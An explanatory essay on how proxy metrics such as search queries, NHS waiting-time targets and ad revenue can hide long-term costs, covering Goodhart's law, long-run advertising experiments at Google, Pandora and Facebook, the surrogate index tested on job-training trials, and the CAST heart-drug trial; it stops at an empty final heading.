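# Metrics that hide long-term costs, and ways to bring those costs to light

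## What a proxy metric is and how it can hide costs

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure in place of the outcome they care about, called the target outcome. The target outcome, such as health, learning or well-being, is usually slow to appear or hard to count. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, and governments often use GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year, as a proxy for how well its people are doing. People use proxies because managers and ministers have to make decisions long before they can observe the target outcome, and a rough measure now is often more useful than an exact one in ten years. But a proxy can improve while the target outcome gets worse, and anyone who watches only the proxy will then think the target outcome is improving too.

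### The Bing search fault

Microsoft found an unusually clear case at Bing, its search engine, through an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares how the groups behave. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how a bug in the test gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%.

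Both figures were accurate. People who did not find what they wanted searched again, so the number of queries rose. The ads were more relevant compared with the bad results, so people clicked on more of them and Bing made more money. Bing's executives had two top-level goals, a larger share of all search queries and more revenue per search, and by those standards the bug looked like one of the better changes anyone had tried. Kohavi and colleagues remark that if short tests on these measures were a sound guide, Bing should make its results worse on purpose.

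The test showed a short-run effect, the change that appears while a normal test is running, usually over days or weeks. Microsoft wanted to know the long-run effect, the change that remains once people have adapted, often after months or years. People who keep getting bad results will presumably move to another search engine, but the paper reports no test in which Microsoft left a group of users on the faulty version for months to see how many gave up on it. The argument is hard to doubt for a product that people can abandon in seconds, but the size of the eventual loss is unknown.

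To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users, so that number isn't useful for judging the result. Queries per session should fall when search gets better, because people finish sooner, but it also falls when they give up, so it can be misleading on its own. Sessions per user is the factor to raise, on the assumption that satisfied people come back more often.

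An invented example shows how total queries can mislead. Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries in total. If worse search results push this to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22, a gain of 10%. If the annoyed user later cuts back to 8 sessions, the total drops to 17.6, or 12% below where it started. A short test on the total picks up mostly the gain, because queries per session rise at once while the number of sessions falls later. Bing made sessions per user a key part of the criterion it uses to judge experiments.

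### Four ways to miss a cost

At Bing the cost came later. Kohavi and colleagues compare it to a shop that raises its prices. Takings go up at first, and then customers drift away to competitors. By the time they have gone, the manager may also have changed the stock and the opening hours, and will struggle to tell which decision drove them away. But the shop itself eventually bears this kind of cost, so a patient enough manager would see it.

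Waiting longer may not reveal a cost if it falls on people the metric doesn't cover. In the early 2000s the British government set numerical targets for National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in England, published a star rating for each organisation, and made managers who did badly more likely to lose their jobs. One target limited the wait for a first outpatient appointment. An eye hospital in Bristol met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, based on the hospital's records of clinical incidents. Bevan and Hood think the true number is probably higher. New patients benefited while the harm fell on existing patients, so the hospital's waiting-time figures could have stayed excellent for decades. Economists call a cost that falls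 on people who had no part in the decision an externality.

A cost that nobody routinely counts is also easy to exaggerate once it becomes public. Tony Wright, who chaired the parliamentary committee that published the Bristol evidence, complained in a debate (Hansard, 2004) that the press had inflated the number of patients from tens to hundreds, and then to thousands.

Sometimes the same person receives both the benefit and the cost, but nobody measures the cost. English hospitals had to get patients through the emergency department within four hours. A patient could be treated badly and still leave within three, and the hospital's star rating took no account of the bad treatment. Bevan and Hood point out that a hospital with the top rating could contain a scandalously poor clinical service, and they cite a study that found no relationship between the ratings and the quality of adult critical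 care. There is some evidence that speed came at the expense of quality. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* reports the economist Graham Cookson's finding that the waiting-time targets reduced waits but worsened other measures, such as readmissions to hospital. This is roughly what formal models of optimising an incomplete objective predict, since in those models the things left out of the objective suffer.

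Finally, an average can hide a cost that falls on a few people, even when the data include that cost. Ambulance services in England had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood report strong allegations, though no firm finding, that some services did this by moving their depots from the countryside into towns. Out of every hundred calls, a hypothetical service gets 80 from urban patients and 20 from rural ones. It reaches 56 of the urban patients and 10 of the rural ones in time, or 66% overall. After moving a depot into town, it reaches 72 urban patients and 3 rural ones. It now meets the 75% target, but the share of rural patients it reaches in time has fallen from 50% to 15%. A separate figure for rural calls would be enough to expose this.

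Real cases tend to combine these. The Bristol patients lost their sight some time after the cancelled appointments, they were few, and the target did not cover them.

### When the measure becomes a target

The Bing fault raised the numbers by accident. A separate problem is that people change what they do once they know a number will decide their budget, pay or reputation.

The best-known statement of this comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy, hoping to control inflation. That amount can be measured in several ways, and each country picked the total that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals could explain some of the breakdowns, but they seemed worst for the totals used as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart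 told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The version most people quote is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It goes back to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in 1997 in *‘Improving ratings’*, an article about the auditing of British universities. Strathern's wording is stronger than Goodhart's because it states without exceptions what he claimed only as a tendency.

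A target for farmland birds shows why a proxy can stop tracking the goal it stands for. In a debate recorded in Hansard, Wright repeated a remark by Andrew Turnbull, then the head of the British civil service, that the easiest way to have more farmland birds is to breed them in cages and release them. The government wanted better care of the countryside, and the number of birds was a fair indicator of that for as long as nobody had a reason to produce birds some other way.

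The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view in the same period by studying how governments evaluate social programmes. Versions of his law date from 1969, so it may well be older than Goodhart's. According to Campbell's law, the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to distort the process it was meant to monitor. For instance, schools in Texarkana hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid the contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, and it took an outside evaluator to discover this. The scores stopped being evidence of what the children knew, and the lessons got worse.

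English hospitals and ambulance services provided many more examples. Investigators found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, and Bevan and Hood show the kind of pattern this left, with suspiciously many responses recorded at eight minutes. In 2004/05, the official share of emergency patients seen within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been seen that quickly. Faulty memory probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Some hospitals met a rule to find patients a bed within 12 hours by putting trolleys in hallways and classing them as beds.

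Waits for hospital admission in England probably did fall under the targets, though with losses elsewhere that nobody added up. At the end of March 2003, almost no patient on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for planned admission. The figures for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, were 10%, 16% and 22%. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, an article in the medical journal BMJ, reports that auditors made spot checks at 55 NHS organisations and concluded that reporting errors did not undermine the national trends. Nearly all the people running health, police and education services who gave evidence to Wright's committee wanted to keep targets in some form, because targets gave their work a focus. Bevan and Hood, however, say that nobody knows how far unmeasured losses offset the improvements.

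### What counts as welfare

Whether something is a cost depends on how we define a person's welfare, and philosophers have never agreed on a definition. Some say that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Others say that welfare depends only on the pleasure and suffering a person feels. A third group thinks that certain goods, such as health, knowledge and friendship, benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

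Glaucoma is an eye disease that can destroy sight so gradually that a patient notices nothing for years. If a hospital cancels a patient's check-up and the disease begins to damage his sight, theories of welfare disagree about when he becomes worse off. If welfare is a list of goods that includes health, he is worse off from the day the damage begins. The same is true if welfare means satisfied preferences, since he wants to keep his sight even if he doesn't know he is losing it. But if only felt experience counts, he is not worse off until he begins to stumble or worry. He might give the hospital full marks in a satisfaction survey in the same week that an eye test would have shown the damage. Someone choosing whether to pay for the survey or the eye test is therefore taking a side in the dispute, usually without noticing.

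Companies that rely on clicks and purchases lean towards the preference view, because they assume that people choose what they want. But when Bing users with poor results chose to search again and click on the ads, they were choosing from worse options, so their choices don't show that they preferred the poor results.

In practice the three views overlap a good deal. For example, blindness is eventually bad under all of them. They differ on subtler cases, such as a pastime that people enjoy and would choose again but that leaves them knowing less or sleeping badly.

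### Ways to bring the costs to light

Bing responded by no longer judging changes by revenue alone. Kohavi and colleagues advise raising revenue only where this does not harm measures such as sessions per user. Many companies now call such a measure a guardrail metric, meaning that it must not fall below a set level, whatever happens to the main metric. Guardrails also help with the opposite mistake of distrusting every large gain. Kohavi gives an example in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a later book with the same title as the paper. Bing tried a new layout for its ad titles, and revenue jumped so much that an automatic alarm went off, but this time there was no fault. The change raised revenue by 12%, over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly harming the main measures of user experience, and the result held up when Microsoft repeated the test.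 However, guardrails can't protect against harm to things nobody has thought to measure.

The most direct way to reveal costs that come later is to run a long experiment with a holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version for months or years while everyone else moves to the new one. This is slow, and running a test longer does not always make its results more precise. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key metrics, the margin of error did not shrink as a test went on. When waiting is not possible, analysts can use several short-run measures to forecast the long-run outcome. This forecast is called a surrogate index.

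When costs arise in a dimension that a metric ignores, more measures are needed to show them. A dashboard displays several indicators side by side and lets the reader weigh them, while a composite index combines them into one number using weights that someone has to choose and defend.

Externality accounts estimate the costs that fall on outsiders, such as people living downwind of a power station, and compare them with the benefits, usually in money. When the harm is far in the future, the total depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the accountant reduces future costs to compare them with present ones. Damage worth £100 in fifty years counts as about £37 today at a rate of 2%, and about £9 at 5%.

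## Advertising at Google and Pandora: revenue today against users' later behaviour

The Bing fault raised revenue by accident, but a company can do the same on purpose by showing more ads, and a short test will usually suggest that it should. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, break advertising revenue into four factors:

revenue = sessions × ads per session × clicks per ad × price per click

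When a company raises its ad load (the amount of advertising it shows each user), the second factor rises the same day. The other three can fall later, because users may learn to ignore the ads, visit less often or leave, and advertisers who get less for their money may stop bidding.

Suppose a site has 1,000 sessions a day with 4 ads in each, users click on 2% of the ads, and advertisers pay 50p a click. The site earns £40 a day. Adding a fifth ad to each session raises this to £50. If sessions then drop to 950 a day over the following year and the click rate drops to 1.5%, revenue falls to about £36 a day, less than the site earned with four ads. These numbers are invented, and whether a real site would lose revenue this way depends on how much the extra ads reduce sessions and the click rate over time.

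### How Google isolated learning

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, studied ads on Google's search pages. They call it "ads blindness" when users become less inclined to click on ads, and "ads sightedness" when they become more inclined. Both are kinds of user learning, a change in behaviour that comes from past experience with the product.

It is hard to measure learning by running an A/B test for months and watching the gap between the groups, because other things can also change the gap. Say group A sees the usual ads and group B sees more of them. The groups will click at different rates from the first day because their pages are different. If the gap has shifted slightly three months later, the cause could be learning, but it could also be the Christmas season, or an update elsewhere in the system that matters more on crowded pages. In *Experiment design and modeling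 for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain that learning is often much subtler than the immediate effect of the change, so even a small drift in the immediate effect can hide it. They found it "basically impossible" to correct for this drift with statistical models, so they redesigned the experiment.

They added a post-period after the test, during which both groups get identical treatment and the analysts go on comparing them. If people from group B now click less on the same ads, their months in group B must have changed them. A similar comparison before the test checks that the groups started out alike. The drawback is that the analysts can't measure the change until the test is over, which can take several months.

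To measure learning as it happened, Google added a group that it redrew every day. It tracked users by cookies, small files that a website stores in the browser. One set of cookies stayed in group B throughout. Each day Google also picked a new set at random from a large pool that normally got the usual ads, and gave it B's ads for that day. Both sets got the same kind of page on the same date, so the season and any system updates affected them equally. Only the fixed set had a long history with B, so the difference between the two click rates measured how much its users had learned so far.

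The results could be skewed if cookies that survive for months belong to unusual people. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that the changes in clicking followed the quality of the ads people had seen, which the age of the cookies alone would not explain. Among other checks, they found that larger changes to the ads produced larger effects. LinkedIn used the same design with member accounts, which avoids the problem because its users have to log in.

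### The learning curve

Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the learning from ten changes to Google's ad system. In each case the click rate moved quickly at first and then levelled off, and exponential curves with a common learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. Such a curve has the form

L(t) = L∞ × (1 − e^(−kt))

where L(t) is the change in the click rate after t days, L∞ is the change that remains in the end, and k is the learning rate.

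For an invented example, suppose that extra ads raise revenue by 6% at once but eventually reduce the click rate by 10%, and that k is 1/60 per day. If nothing else changes, the figures develop like this:

| Day | Learned change in click rate | Revenue compared with the usual ads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +6.0% |
| 14 | −2.1% | +3.8% |
| 50 | −5.7% | about 0% |
| 90 | −7.8% | −2.2% |
| Eventually | −10.0% | −4.6% |

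A two-week test would end with revenue comfortably ahead, and the loss would begin in the eighth week.

A common learning rate lets analysts stop early and still work out where the curve will end. With this value of k, 78% of the learning has happened by day 90, so an analyst who measures a 7.8% drop that day can divide by 0.78 to get the full 10%. The method fails if people learn at a different rate from the one assumed. At LinkedIn, members who visited daily settled into new habits faster than those who rarely visited, and Yan and colleagues found that most long-term effects were still growing after three months.

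### What Google changed

Hohnhold and O'Brien concluded that learning depends on quality, meaning the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. People who had seen good ads became more willing to click on others. Google could therefore forecast learning from short tests, but only roughly, because each data point for the forecasting model took a study of about three months. The forecasts worked for a fairly wide range of changes to which ads appeared, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

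In 2011 Google altered the auction that decides which ads appear and in what order, so that it took account of the long-term effect of showing each ad. Internal slides that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) released as an exhibit in an antitrust case contain a formula of this kind:

long-term value = bid × predicted click rate − blindness cost

If an advertiser bids £2 for a click and Google expects 3% of viewers to click, showing the ad is worth 6p. That is more than a blindness cost of 4p, so Google would show it. An ad with a bid of £3 and a click rate of 1% is worth only 3p, so Google would leave it out, even though it would have brought in money that day.

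The effects on smartphones were strong, and Google cut the ad load in its mobile search by about 50% over two years. *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* (Gwern, 2017) quotes the Google researchers' account of one step in this reduction, which Google extended to another 10% of its traffic each week for ten weeks. Click rates rose immediately in each batch and then kept climbing, and the researchers attribute the differences between earlier and later batches to learning. Gwern points out that they give no figures for how many people left Google or used it more. The researchers estimated that the response would be strong enough to raise revenue in the long run, and Hohnhold and colleagues later described the business impact as positive without saying how large it was.

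The slides give more detail about timing for another set of changes, which Google named Melting Pot. Google sharply reduced its ad load by raising the minimum score an ad needed to appear. Revenue per thousand searches fell steeply and took several weeks to recover, and total revenue took several months. Google would probably have abandoned the changes if it had judged them on two weeks' revenue. However, raising the minimum also raises the price advertisers pay, and the slides describe the two effects as inseparable. Some of the recovered revenue may therefore have come from higher prices rather than from users becoming more willing to click.

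### Twenty-one months at Pandora

Google was mainly watching people who kept searching but stopped clicking on ads, while Pandora, an American internet radio service, worried that people would stop listening. Its free version interrupts the music with audio ads. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that Pandora ran with almost 35 million listeners for 21 months from June 2014.

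Pandora varied the number of ad breaks an hour (three, four or six) and the number of ads in each break (one, two, or alternating between one and two). Each of the nine combinations went to 1% of listeners, and another 10% formed a control group on the normal schedule. Listeners stayed in the same group throughout.

The heaviest schedule allowed 12 ads an hour and the lightest 3, but the groups heard averages of about 5.0 and 2.7, because Pandora could not sell every slot, ads played only between songs, and the experiment covered only the mobile app, which accounted for about 80% of listening. Goli and colleagues therefore related the average number of ads each group heard per hour to the group's average listening. They did not compare individuals within a group, because the number of ads people hear depends partly on their own habits.

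In the final month of the experiment, each extra ad per hour reduced listening time by 2.1% and the number of days on which people listened by 1.9%. The elasticity of listening time, its percentage change for each 1% increase in advertising, was about −0.02 early on and settled at −0.07 after 12 to 15 months. A test of a month or two could have understated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

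Fewer days of listening accounted for 42% of the decline in listening time, and people who had stopped altogether by the final month accounted for another 40%. Only about 18% came from shorter listening on the days when people did use Pandora. Goli and colleagues suggest that the length of a session often depends on something outside the app, such as the length of a commute. These results fit with Bing's decision to track how often people come back.

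More ads may still have been a good deal for Pandora. The company's agreement with the researchers ruled out a full cost-benefit analysis, but a rough estimate is possible. One extra ad per hour was an increase of about 28% on the normal 3.6. Even with 2% fewer listening hours, Pandora would play about 25% more ads in total, so advertising revenue would rise unless advertisers paid much less for each ad. The eventual drop in listening was three times what a short test would have found, but the revenue lost from it was probably still small next to the extra income.

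The extra ads also led some listeners to buy Pandora's ad-free subscription, which cost $4.99 a month. Each additional ad per hour raised the share of listeners who had a subscription at the end of the experiment by 0.14 percentage points, which is worth about 0.75 cents a month for every listener in the group. It also raised the share who had stopped using Pandora by 0.34 points, so more than two listeners left for each new subscriber. The ratio was nearly four to one among listeners aged 18 to 24 and about one to one among those over 55, although the estimate of departures in the older group is imprecise.

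### The wrong sign in Pandora's records

Long experiments are slow and expensive. Goli and colleagues tested whether a company could get the same answers from its ordinary records, using the 18 million listeners in the control group. These listeners were all on the same schedule, but they heard different numbers of ads because advertisers wanted to reach some of them more than others.

In these records, listeners who heard more ads were less likely to subscribe, by about 0.10 percentage points for each additional ad per hour. Adjusting for age, postcode and earlier listening, as analysts usually do to remove bias, increased the difference to 0.14 points. The experiment had found an effect of that size in the opposite direction, with more ads leading to more subscriptions. Cutting ads would therefore have reduced subscriptions, but a manager relying on the records would have expected it to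 increase them, perhaps reasoning that heavy advertising stops people from getting attached enough to Pandora to pay for it.

Estimates based on the records correctly showed that ads reduced listening time, but they exaggerated the loss. In the experiment, each extra ad per hour reduced listening by 2.1%. The simple comparison gave 3.5% and the adjusted one 6.3%. A more elaborate method, which used the fact that advertisers favour certain ages in certain cities, gave 11.5%. Goli and colleagues think much of the error came from limits on how often one person can hear the same ad. People who listen all day use up the ads available to them, which lowers their ad load. An analyst could mistake this pattern for evidence that fewer ads make people listen more.

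### Hiding ads on Facebook

In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) changed the ads that some Facebook users saw, without the company's involvement. They recruited 1,810 American users who installed a Chrome extension on their computers. After six weeks of observation, the extension hid nearly all ads for 413 people, while 414 others served as the control group. The rest took part in a separate test of ad targeting.

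Hiding the ads cut the ad load by 82%, but people spent only 6% more time on Facebook, or about 40 extra seconds a day. That increase was not statistically significant in the preregistered analysis. People viewed 9% more posts and comments. Effects were similar when the researchers followed people for 19 weeks.

The Facebook and Pandora results are closer than they seem, because 6% divided by 82% gives an elasticity of about −0.07, the same as Pandora's long-run figure. Pandora's listeners were three times as sensitive as a short test would have suggested, but still not very sensitive. The two results differ mainly in timing, since the effect at Pandora kept growing for a year or more, while the effect on Facebook did not visibly grow.

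Nineteen weeks may have been too short to show the full effect, since Pandora's was far from complete by then. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also cite a nine-year Facebook experiment with an elasticity of 0.094 in absolute value, so the eventual effect on Facebook is probably not much larger. The comparison covered 827 people, so chance could also have hidden some growth. An analysis of the same data that gives less weight to extreme users yields an elasticity of −0.16.

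The sample probably leaned towards people who tolerate ads. The researchers recruited through ads on Facebook, partly to exclude anyone with an ad blocker, and people who had already left Facebook because of its ads could not take part. The extension also worked only in a desktop browser, so participants still saw ads if they also used Facebook on their phones. Facebook users can scroll past an ad in a second, while Pandora listeners have to wait for it to finish. Yan and colleagues make a similar point about LinkedIn, where ads in the feed are probably less intrusive than audio ads. Showing more ads on LinkedIn still brought in more revenue after three months, although the gain was shrinking.

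The separate test of targeting did find a delayed drop in use. For 538 people, the extension replaced the ads Facebook had chosen for them with ads chosen for someone else, keeping the number of ads the same. Clicks on ads fell sharply. Time on Facebook showed no clear change in the first six weeks, but over the full 19 weeks it was 13% lower than in a control group. This agrees with Google's finding that people respond to the quality of the ads they have seen, and suggests that the number of ads can be a poor guide to how much they put people off. Users may even welcome search ads that answer their questions. Goli and colleagues cite an experiment in which more prominent ads led people to use a search engine more.

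Experiments that assign individual users at random can also miss effects that pass between people, such as readers sharing fewer links to a site they find annoying. Gwern tried to measure these effects on a personal website in 2017 by switching banner ads on and off for everyone in random two-day blocks over 288 days. Gwern estimated that showing the ads to every visitor would reduce traffic by 14%, much more than expected. The experiment covered only one site, and some people saw ads on days meant to be ad-free because the switch followed each visitor's local date.

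### Useful to the firm, or good for the user

The main outcomes in all three studies are useful to a company, but none measures users' welfare. Google counted clicks on ads, Pandora counted hours and days of listening, and subscriptions, and the Facebook researchers counted time spent and posts viewed. Someone who hates the ads on Pandora but has no better way to hear music may listen as much as before, and her irritation won't appear in the data. A low elasticity means that a company can add ads without losing many people, but the people who stay may still mind the ads a great deal.

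Increases in subscriptions or time spent can also mislead. A listener who pays $4.99 a month to escape the extra ads counts as a success for Pandora, but he may have been happier with the free version before the ads increased. If someone spends more time on Facebook once the ads are gone, it is unclear whether she benefits. Continued use is often treated as a measure of welfare, but that assumption is much more doubtful for social media feeds.

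Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues came closer to measuring welfare by asking people how much money they would need to give up Facebook for four weeks. Hiding the ads made no significant difference to the answers, though the sample was too small for a precise estimate. Collis describes a much longer comparison in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Facebook keeps a group of users out of its experiments to measure the experiments' combined effect, and this allowed the researchers to study people who had gone without ads for years. After nine years, these people did not value Facebook significantly more than people who saw the ads.

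This is fairly good evidence that ads do not take away much of what people get from Facebook, at least if welfare means getting what one wants. It is weaker evidence about how the ads feel, because people asked to put a price on losing their friends' posts and photos may hardly think about the ads. Ads can also change what people buy, for better or worse, and a question about giving up Facebook would not measure that.

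## Forecasting long-run effects: the surrogate index and a California job-training trial

Pandora waited 21 months to find out how its listeners would react to more ads. A government that wants to know whether smaller classes raise people's earnings as adults would have to wait decades, but it has to set next year's school budget now. It will usually have early evidence such as test scores, but if reading scores rise and maths scores fall, somebody has to decide how much each should count. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) proposes weighting each short-run measure by how well it has predicted the long-run outcome in the past.

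Medical researchers have long used single measures in a similar way. They often judge a cancer drug by whether it shrinks tumours, because differences in survival can take years to appear. They call tumour size a surrogate for survival. Athey and colleagues combine many short-run measures and work out when the combination gives the right answer.

### How the forecast works

The method needs two datasets. One comes from an experiment and records who got the new policy and each person's short-run outcomes. The other follows different people long enough to record both the same short-run outcomes and the long-run outcome. It doesn't need to record who got the policy.

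The surrogate index is the long-run outcome that we would expect for a person with given short-run results:

surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

Y is the long-run outcome, S is the set of short-run measures, and X is whatever the analyst knew about the person beforehand, such as age or past earnings. E[Y | S, X] is the average of Y among people in the long-running data who share those values of S and X. The analyst estimates this relationship, uses it to calculate an index for everyone in the experiment, and compares the two groups:

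forecast effect = average index in the treatment group − average index in the control group

Suppose a school district tries daily test drills and attendance prizes on randomly chosen ten-year-olds, and wants to know how many more of them will finish secondary school as a result. In records of earlier pupils, each extra mark on a test at age eleven went with a chance of finishing that was 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra day of attendance a year with a chance 1 percentage point higher. After a year, pupils in the programme score 4 marks higher than the control group and attend 3 more days.

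forecast = (4 × 0.5) + (3 × 1) = 5 percentage points

This is right only if three assumptions hold. First, the two groups must have been alike before the programme began, which random assignment takes care of. Second, the link between early results and finishing school must be the same for these pupils as for the earlier ones. Athey and colleagues call this comparability, and it would fail if the district had since made its final exams easier for weak pupils. Third, pupils with the same marks and attendance must be equally likely to finish school whether or not they were in the programme, an assumption called surrogacy.

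Surrogacy fails if part of the effect bypasses the short-run measures. Suppose the drills make children dislike school, which doesn't affect their behaviour until they are fifteen but then lowers the share who finish by 7 points. The true effect is 5 − 7 = −2 points, but the forecast is still +5. The district couldn't detect the error, because neither dataset covers both the programme and the share who finish. Athey and colleagues prove that nobody can test the assumptions with only these two datasets.

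Surrogacy also fails if something hidden affects both the early results and the later ones. Children of rich parents may get higher marks and also finish school for reasons unrelated to their marks. If an extra mark really adds only 0.2 points to a pupil's chances, the forecast should have been 3.8 points instead of 5.

Using more measures makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of forecasting purchases from clicks on ads. If the old ads were informative, clicks on them will have predicted purchases well, but a forecast based on clicks will be far too high for a new clickbait ad. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website should reduce the error.

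### The GAIN trial

GAIN was a California programme that helped welfare recipients find work. The research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of it in six counties in the late 1980s, and economists later compiled nine years of records for people in four of those counties. In Riverside County the effect on employment was large at first and then faded, so a short test would have exaggerated the long-run effect.

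Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-run results and tried to forecast them. The Riverside trial had 4,405 people in GAIN and 1,040 in the control group. The long-run data came from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring which of them had been in GAIN. They used each person's employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters to forecast the average employment rate over all 36 quarters. GAIN had in fact raised this rate by 6.4 percentage points in Riverside.

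| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Forecast of the nine-year effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters the forecast was nearly right, while simply projecting the effect so far into the future would have given almost twice the true figure. The forecast for earnings was also close, at $239 a quarter against a true gain of $249.

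The six-quarter forecast for employment was also more precise than the direct nine-year estimate, with a 35% smaller standard error. An ordinary trial would need more than twice as many participants to gain that much precision. Whether someone has a job in year eight depends mostly on things unrelated to GAIN, and a forecast based on the first 18 months leaves out that noise.

The test was slightly easier than it sounds, because the nine-year average includes the six quarters the analysts had already seen. But the forecast still does well without them, at about 5.0 points compared with a true effect of about 5.3 over the remaining seven and a half years. A bigger worry is that the right number of quarters is clear only in hindsight. An analyst who stopped after three would have forecast 4.2 points, and she could not have known from the data available at the time that she should wait.

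With the full records, Athey and colleagues could check their assumptions. Surrogacy looked reasonable with six quarters of data, since being in GAIN made almost no difference to long-run employment beyond what those early measures explained. Comparability failed because people in Riverside had an employment rate about 1 percentage point lower over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early record, a gap too consistent to be chance. This may have done little harm to the estimate of GAIN's effect, because a gap that affects the treatment and control groups equally cancels out when we compare them.

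The forecast's accuracy depends heavily on these assumptions. Without surrogacy, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. With surrogacy but not comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. Athey and colleagues accept that people will doubt surrogacy in any single case, and suggest that researchers build a public library of indices that have matched known long-run results. If six quarters of data proved enough for many job-training programmes, researchers could reasonably trust a six-quarter forecast for the next one.

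### Forecasts that came out too low

Results from Job Corps, a second American training programme, for disadvantaged young people, suggest that such a library would need careful labels. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) used a randomised trial of the programme for a similar test. They forecast weekly earnings in the fourth year from earnings and employment in the second and third. The trial showed a gain of $15.30 a week, but the standard surrogate index gave only $7.05. Hung and Chen made both datasets by randomly splitting the same trial, so a failure of comparability can't explain the error.

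They think the problem is that trainees give up work while they train, which lowers their early earnings. In most data, people with low early earnings go on to earn little, often because they have fewer skills. The index therefore predicts low later earnings for trainees, although their low early earnings are partly an investment. Riverside had urged people to take any job they could find, so good early results there were a fair sign of later ones.

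Hung and Chen tried to correct for hidden ability using two indirect indicators of it, whether people had a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was their first language. This raised the forecast to $16.43, close to the true value, but the margin of error ran from about $1 to $32. The evidence that surrogacy failed is barely statistically significant.

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the method on nine trials in poorer countries, with follow-ups of 5 to 20 years. The programmes included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. On average the forecasts were about half the size of the true effects, and their standard errors were also about half as large, so an analyst could be confident in a number that was much too small. Bernard and colleagues took their long-running data from each trial's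 own control group, which should have made the data more comparable. They suspect that the early surveys missed some of the ways the programmes worked.

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating a forecast as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That is sensible on average, but the errors varied a good deal across outcomes, and some forecasts were too high. Adding background information about the participants made most versions of the method worse. They say this may be because hidden differences between people had been pushing the forecasts up, partly offsetting the effects that the surveys missed.

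### The heart drugs that raised deaths

A forecast of half a good programme's true benefit would still favour the programme. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), however, the surrogate predicted a benefit from drugs that increased deaths.

People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra beats. Drugs could suppress these beats, so it seemed reasonable to hope that they would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in 1987 to test this. Doctors first gave the drugs to patients with at least six extra beats an hour, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats were suppressed to receive either an active drug or a placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 75% of the 2,309 patients recruited by then. The comparison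 therefore included only patients for whom the drugs had worked, as judged by the surrogate, the rate of extra beats.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. That is 7.7% against 3.0%, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. There were 33 non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular heartbeats among patients on the drugs, which should have prevented both, compared with 9 among those on placebo. The researchers stopped giving patients the two drugs in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

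Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and people with better surrogate results tend to do better, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. This can happen when the treatment has a harmful effect that bypasses the surrogate, as in the school example. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a version from cancer research in which the doses that improve the surrogate most are also the most likely to kill the patient. The surrogate may also be only a sign of the underlying problem. If extra beats and sudden death both come from damage to the heart, removing the beats may leave the risk of death unchanged, though this could not by itself explain why deaths rose.

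CAST's investigators could not say how the drugs had killed people. Fainting, angina, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so adding them to an index would probably not have corrected the forecast. A randomised trial that counted deaths exposed the harm.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's warning to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied.

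### What online platforms have found

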